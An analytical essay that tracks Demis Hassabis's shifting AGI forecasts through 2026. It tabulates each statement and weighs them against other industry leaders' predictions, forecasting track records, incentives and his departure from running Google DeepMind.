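Musk's date has passed, and AI Forecast Ledger lists it as a miss. Amodei's two to three years have not yet passed. His prediction about software developers has less than two months left and will very probably prove wrong as worded, because even the best agents still fail on most freelance projects. Li's estimate can be proved wrong in the next seven years only if AGI arrives in that time.

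The 2027 scenario has proved more accurate than its critics expected. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites an estimate that events have moved 70 to 90 per cent as fast as in the scenario. If that pace continued, the events the scenario places at the end of 2027 would happen between spring 2028 and early 2029.

In November 2026 Legg put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50 per cent, and provisionally at 65 per cent, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Hassabis, whose bar for AGI is higher, by then expected it within two to three years, so the two founders could both be right.

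When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, its president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" but said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes these remarks from The New Stack. Asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". In a separate interview, he said that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold for AGI, according to Bu's Chinese news report, *OpenAI总裁：Astra是首个“在10万块GPU上训练的模型*. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived.

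AGI Society points out that neither man named a definition or a test. OpenAI's own definition would be the obvious one to use, and Astra probably doesn't meet it, since even its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, fell short of the standard Epoch AI sets for an employee. The psychologist Gary Marcus responded to Huang with ten tasks he had drawn up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, at least eight of which an AGI should manage. Brockman's remark shows how confident OpenAI had become, but it doesn't show whether any of the forecasts is right.

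### The incentive to predict AGI soon

People who run AI companies gain from short timelines, which attract investors, staff and attention. Todd lists this among the reasons to discount their forecasts. The usual reply is that Hassabis named a later date than his rivals. He also had less to gain from an early one, because Google funded his lab, while OpenAI and Anthropic depended on outside investors. He was speaking at an event meant to sell Google's existing products, where telling customers that current systems still couldn't do many things hardly helped.

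This reply weakens the charge that he was hyping AGI to raise money, but it doesn't make him neutral. Anyone who founds a company to build AGI probably already believed it was achievable, even without a financial interest. His view of what is missing also suits him, because if AGI needs planning and world models as well as bigger language models, the lab that built AlphaGo is in a good position. LeCun has the opposite interest, since his company depends on language models not being enough. It seems better to judge both men on their arguments and past accuracy than to try to correct for their biases.

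### The record of earlier forecasts

Of the five forecasts that AI Forecast Ledger had settled by September 2026, only the one that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad had come true. Besides Musk's, the misses included Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90 per cent of code and Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

Todd scored forecasts against eighteen months of progress and reached almost the opposite conclusion: most people had expected too little. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical events, were among the furthest off. In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI reached 94 per cent in September 2026. In a December 2024 survey, more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for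 AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026 OpenAI presented a solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. According to AGI Society, OpenAI said that an internal model generated the proof and that Astra then formalised and verified it.

The two records conflict less than they appear to. The Ledger picks the most prominent predictions, counts one that comes true a few months late as a miss, and has a very small sample of five. Todd found that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and that what they expected within six months tended to happen within six to eighteen. If Amodei's two to three years lengthened by the same factor, the range would be two to nine years, which covers most of Hassabis's window. Eighteen months of data is little basis for extending the pattern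 that far, but it suggests that a late forecast need not be badly wrong.

Forecasters did better on some questions than Todd's examples suggest. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that median predictions of benchmark scores for 2025 were mostly close, except for one large underestimate on a cybersecurity test. According to Todd, most forecasters were also right to expect that AI would have no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

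Forecasts are easiest to score when they are about measurable things, such as test results and revenue. A forecast of AGI also depends on abilities that nobody measures well yet, such as learning on the job or finding a question worth asking. Recent history is a good reason not to dismiss Hassabis's range as hype, and if anything it suggests that his timeline was too long. It is weaker evidence about the last few abilities on his list, because there is no series of past predictions about them to check.

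## How the forecast compares with his other dates

In London in March 2025, Hassabis gave later dates for AGI than he had two months before. By October 2026 he expected AGI in two to three years, which means by late 2029, before the London range begins in 2030.

Each forecast in the table runs from the day Hassabis made it or, for published interviews, from the publication date. Words in quotation marks are his own, and the other entries are paraphrases.

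| Date | Occasion | What he said | Forecast window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Founding of DeepMind | "solve intelligence" | none |
| 2 May 2023 | Wall Street Journal conference | "just a few years, maybe within a decade away" | by May 2033 |
| Autumn 2024 | Second-hand quotation | "as soon as 10 years" | from autumn 2034 |
| 23 January 2025 | Interview with Kantrowitz | "probably three to five years away" | January 2028 to January 2030 |
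| Early 2025 | Paris, as the moderator later recalled | a 50 per cent chance by the end of the decade | even odds by the end of 2029 or 2030 |
| 17 March 2025 | London | over the next five to ten years | March 2030 to March 2035 |
| April 2025 | *60 Minutes* | five to ten years away | April 2030 to April 2035 |
| May 2025 | Google I/O | just after 2030 | about 2031 |
| 4 December 2025 | Axios summit, San Francisco | "like 5 to 10 years away" | December 2030 to December 2035 |
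| 20 January 2026 | Davos | "still on the same kind of timeline" | even odds by the end of 2029 or 2030 |
| February 2026 | New Delhi | "maybe in the next five to eight years" | February 2031 to February 2034 |
| February 2026 | India, in another report | "maybe within the next five years" | by February 2031 |
| April 2026 | Interview | a very good chance within five years | by April 2031 |
| May 2026 | Stanford | 2030, "plus or minus a year" | 2029 to 2031 |
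| May 2026 | Interview with Axios | around 2030, possibly 2029 | 2029 or 2030 |
| October 2026 | Wall Street Journal profile | two to three years | October 2028 to October 2029 |

### Before 2025

At Stanford, according to McDowell's transcript, Hassabis recalled telling investors that DeepMind would solve intelligence, by which he meant building AGI, and then use it to solve everything else. The founding plan, as he described it, included no dates. He soon wondered whether DeepMind was ten or even twenty years too early, as the early Atari system was failing to win a point at Pong and the money was running out.

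His 2023 forecast is too loose to compare with the later ones. Bove (2023), in *CEO of Google’s DeepMind says we could be ‘just a few years’*, quotes him as saying that AGI "could be" a few years off, or within a decade. This gives only a possibility and a distant limit, so it is compatible with almost everything he has said since. The exception is a remark attributed to him in autumn 2024, "as soon as 10 years", which makes ten years the minimum if taken literally, but the remark deserves little weight without the rest of the sentence.

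### From January to December 2025

When Kantrowitz asked in January 2025 whether AGI was a couple of years off, Hassabis said it was probably three to five. That range ends on 23 January 2030, and the range he gave in London less than eight weeks later begins on 17 March 2030, so the two don't overlap. The midpoint moved from January 2029 to September 2032, a shift of more than three and a half years.

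The "three to five years" window ends only 53 days before the "five to ten years" window begins, because he made the two statements 53 days apart. Someone who thought AGI was about five years away could have given either forecast, so the change may not be the sharp loss of confidence it looks like.

At Davos in January 2026, Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor of The Economist, told Hassabis that the year before he had given a 50 per cent chance of AGI by the end of the decade. She seems to have meant a conversation she moderated in Paris in early 2025, shortly before the London event. If she remembered it correctly, that estimate is some evidence of what he thought in London.

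Hassabis repeated the London range in April 2025, according to CBS News' *What's next in artificial intelligence according to a tech visionary*. Axios' *Google leaders see AGI arriving around 2030* reports that a month later, at Google's developer conference, an interviewer asked him and Google co-founder Sergey Brin whether AGI would come before or after 2030. Brin chose just before and Hassabis just after. Hassabis's answer was narrower than the London range and close to its early end.

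In December he told Axios that AGI was "like 5 to 10 years away if you were to ask me". He had given the same range in London nearly nine months earlier, so his forecast window had moved back by that much. The shift probably just reflects a habit of speaking in round numbers, since keeping to the London dates would have meant saying "a bit over four to a bit over nine years". Still, he hadn't visibly brought the date forward, even though AI improved quickly that year.

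### The figures from 2026

Several of the 2026 figures are reported differently in their original sources. Fortune (2026) reports that Hassabis said at Davos that there was a 50 per cent chance of AGI within the decade, and Digital Watch Observatory's *The Day After AGI* (2026) also attributes the estimate to him. In the World Economic Forum's transcript, however, Minton Beddoes mentions the number, and Hassabis replies, "I think I'm still on the same kind of timeline", without repeating it. His agreement with a summary of an old forecast is weaker evidence of what he believed than a number he had volunteered would be.

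The December range also fits badly with what he had said in San Francisco less than seven weeks earlier. The range starts in December 2030, so if he gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, he gave it nearly a 50% chance of arriving before the range started.

The reports from India give different timelines. Business Today (2026) quotes Hassabis as saying "maybe in the next five to eight years", but also says he suggested AGI could be a reality by the end of the decade, although even five years from February 2026 is February 2031. Outlook Business' *AGI among Most Momentous Periods in Human History, Requires Careful Navigation* quotes him as saying "maybe within the next five years", which makes five years the latest date rather than the earliest. In both reports he speaks of a "threshold moment" with AGI "on the horizon". He may have given two similar speeches, or one reporter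 may have misheard him.

April's "very good chance" within five years comes from *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), published by the Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻. The article also reports that at Stanford he gave a range of three to five years, with an error of no more than one year. But according to McDowell's transcript, he said AGI was only a few years away, "maybe like 20, 30 plus or minus a year". Software produced the transcript, and "20, 30" must be a mistake for 2030, because twenty or thirty years is not a few. In 2026, 2030 is about four years away, so plus or minus one year gives three to five. The Chinese outlet probably had a converted figure like this and then counted the error a second time.

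Stanford posted the recording of Hassabis's forecast on 18 June, but the interviewer mentions a line he had delivered at a Google event "earlier this week", which dates the conversation to May. He gave much the same forecast in an interview for Axios' *DeepMind CEO: AI agents are a "practice run" for AGI* (2026), where he still broadly expected AGI around 2030 but now saw 2029 as a possibility.

The October figure comes from a profile in the Wall Street Journal. Kanchwala reports that Hassabis now expected AGI within two to three years and said, "I'm updating nearer and nearer." Counted from late October, that window ends almost five months before the London one begins, but it falls entirely within the one he gave Kantrowitz in January 2025.

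### Whether one belief fits them all

These statements are hard to compare because they are different kinds of claim. A 50 per cent chance by the end of the decade gives a median, the date by which AGI is as likely as not. A "very good chance" within five years implies a median less than five years away, since a very good chance is more than 50 per cent. The range of five to ten years is vaguer than either because it has no probability attached, and in London he was talking only about a start towards AGI.

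Two ranges with no overlap can come from the same belief. As an invented example, suppose that in March 2025 someone gave AGI a 20 per cent chance of arriving within three years, 50 per cent within five and 80 per cent within ten. "Three to five years" and "five to ten years" would each cover 30 per cent of the probability, and neither would be a better summary than the other. The January range would run from an early case to the best guess, and the London range from the best guess to a late case.

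If Hassabis always had roughly the middle of 2030 in mind, his ranges should have come down as the date approached.

| Forecast | Years left until mid-2030 | Years he gave |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 5.4 | three to five |
| London, March 2025 | 5.3 | five to ten |
| San Francisco, December 2025 | 4.6 | five to ten |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 4.4 | five to eight |
| April 2026 | 4.2 | within five |
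| October 2026 | 3.7 | two to three |

His London and April 2026 statements fit. Those from Paris, Google I/O, Davos and the two conversations in May 2026 all point to 2030 or close to it. The January 2025, San Francisco and New Delhi ranges each miss mid-2030 by about half a year, which could be rounding in casual speech. The autumn 2024 remark doesn't fit at all. The October 2026 statement misses by the most, though only by a little. He said it was a change, which is a stronger reason to treat it as one than the size of the gap.

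This test is generous because a range passes if only one end is near 2030. Someone who heard "five to ten years" in London and took the middle would have expected AGI in late 2032. Read that way, his forecasts got much later in 2025 and then much earlier in 2026. The case for a steady belief therefore depends on the occasions when someone asked him directly about 2030. He accepted that date at Davos and stayed close to it at Google I/O, so a steady belief is the better reading.

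The size of the 2026 revision also depends on how the London forecast is read. If "five years" was his best guess, it pointed to March 2030. The middle of the October window is April 2029, so he brought the date forward by only about eleven months. His estimate of the time remaining fell by more, from 60 months to 30, because 19 months had passed between the two forecasts. Measured from the middle of the London range, the revision was nearly three and a half years.

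### His reasons for moving

Hassabis attributed the change in spring 2026 to AI agents. At Stanford he said agents and their use of tools had become "genuinely useful" that year, and that "several things that I thought were maybe a bit further out" had arrived and were coming together. He told the news site Semafor that coding was "starting to work properly" and that AI was speeding up parts of science and mathematics. Axios reports that he had also become more confident that the industry had found the right technical path.

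He had said in January what might change his mind. At Davos that month, he called it an open question whether AI could improve itself without a human in the loop, and said such a system "could speed things up" if it worked. In May he told Axios that a "soft" form of self-improvement had begun, because coding agents were making engineers much more productive. The systems were not yet improving on their own. His explanation is more credible because he named the relevant evidence four months before he reported some of it.

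However, new evidence doesn't explain why he gave a later range in London than in January 2025. He mentioned no setback in March, and if anything, the news at the time suggested an earlier date. By May he thought that reasoning models, which do more computing before they answer, might already be part of one of the breakthroughs AGI needed.

There is less evidence about why his October forecast was shorter. 澎湃新闻 names his drug-discovery company, Isomorphic Labs, as one basis for it. Isomorphic had raised $2.1 billion in May and planned to apply for its first human trial by the end of the year. But the article doesn't quote Hassabis making this connection, and it would be odd for him to make it, because better drug design is little evidence of when a general system will arrive. At Stanford he described AlphaFold, which the company builds on, as a specialised system that could have gone on curing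 diseases while AGI took longer.

He also thinks that competition brought AGI closer. He said at Stanford that he would have preferred a research facility like CERN to build it, perhaps ten years later. Instead, chatbots made AI a commercial technology that companies could scale up with money and engineering. So his dates depend partly on how hard companies compete, as well as on how difficult the remaining problems are.

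### Other explanations

A change in his definition of AGI is unlikely to explain the earlier date. According to Asia Business Daily, he says the definition has never changed. His examples have become more demanding, which should have made his dates later. InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»: глава Google DeepMind змінив прогноз щодо появи загального ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the Wall Street Journal interview, reports that in October he still insisted on the word "general", and on consistent reasoning and original ideas.

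The audience probably affected his wording more than his dates. In May 2026 he closed Google's conference by saying that humanity was in the "foothills of the singularity". He told Axios that he had picked terms that were "a little bit provocative", partly because he wanted governments and economists to prepare. That is a good reason to discount the rhetoric, but the date he gave the same week, 2030 plus or minus a year, was no more alarming than the even odds by the end of the decade that he had accepted at Davos in January.

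Hassabis gave the same five-to-ten-year range to business customers in London in March 2025, on American television a month later, and to a technology audience in San Francisco that December. He was trying to lower the London audience's expectations for the next couple of years, but the type of audience doesn't predict the number very well.

Most of the variation in Hassabis's 2025 forecasts comes from imprecise speech. He told Kantrowitz both "a handful of years" and "three to five" in one interview, and he kept saying "five to ten" as time passed. He gave most of these forecasts on the spot in interviews, so small differences between them aren't good evidence that he changed his mind.

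By 2026 his forecasts had become narrower. The London range spanned five years, the Stanford range two and the October range one. Some narrowing is natural as a date gets closer. But at Stanford he also criticised other AI leaders for being "way too certain". He was talking mostly about AI's effects on society, but a one-year window for AGI is also a confident claim, especially from someone who had given a five-year window ten months earlier.

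### His change of role

Between the May and October forecasts, Hassabis gave up running Google DeepMind. In messages to staff on 5 August, he and Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, presented this as a consequence of how near AGI was. Hassabis wrote that he felt it was "close at hand" and wanted time to "focus on the big picture". Pichai said that they had long been discussing such a role, and that Hassabis already spent much of his time on outside engagements. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief technology officer, took over running it and reports to Pichai. Hassabis continues to lead Isomorphic.

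*Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) describes less flattering circumstances. Google's next flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, was months late. Noam Shazeer, who co-led work on Gemini, had left for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis, had gone to Anthropic. Alphabet's shares fell about 5 per cent on news of the reshuffle.

Both accounts may be true. Someone who expects AGI within a few years might rather influence how it arrives than manage delayed products, and Google could have wanted a different manager anyway. If Hassabis had left a thriving lab purely because he thought AGI was near, that would have been better evidence of his confidence than any forecast he gave in an interview. Nobody outside the company can tell how much of the decision was his.

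The new job may also have made it easier for Hassabis to name an early date. On stage with Brin in May 2025, he joked that Brin, who was no longer involved in day-to-day management, only had to call for AGI, while Hassabis had to work out how to deliver it. Brin gave the earlier date that day. Since August, Hassabis's position has been closer to Brin's. But he was already talking about 2029 in May, when he still ran the lab, so the new job can explain only part of his move to an earlier date.
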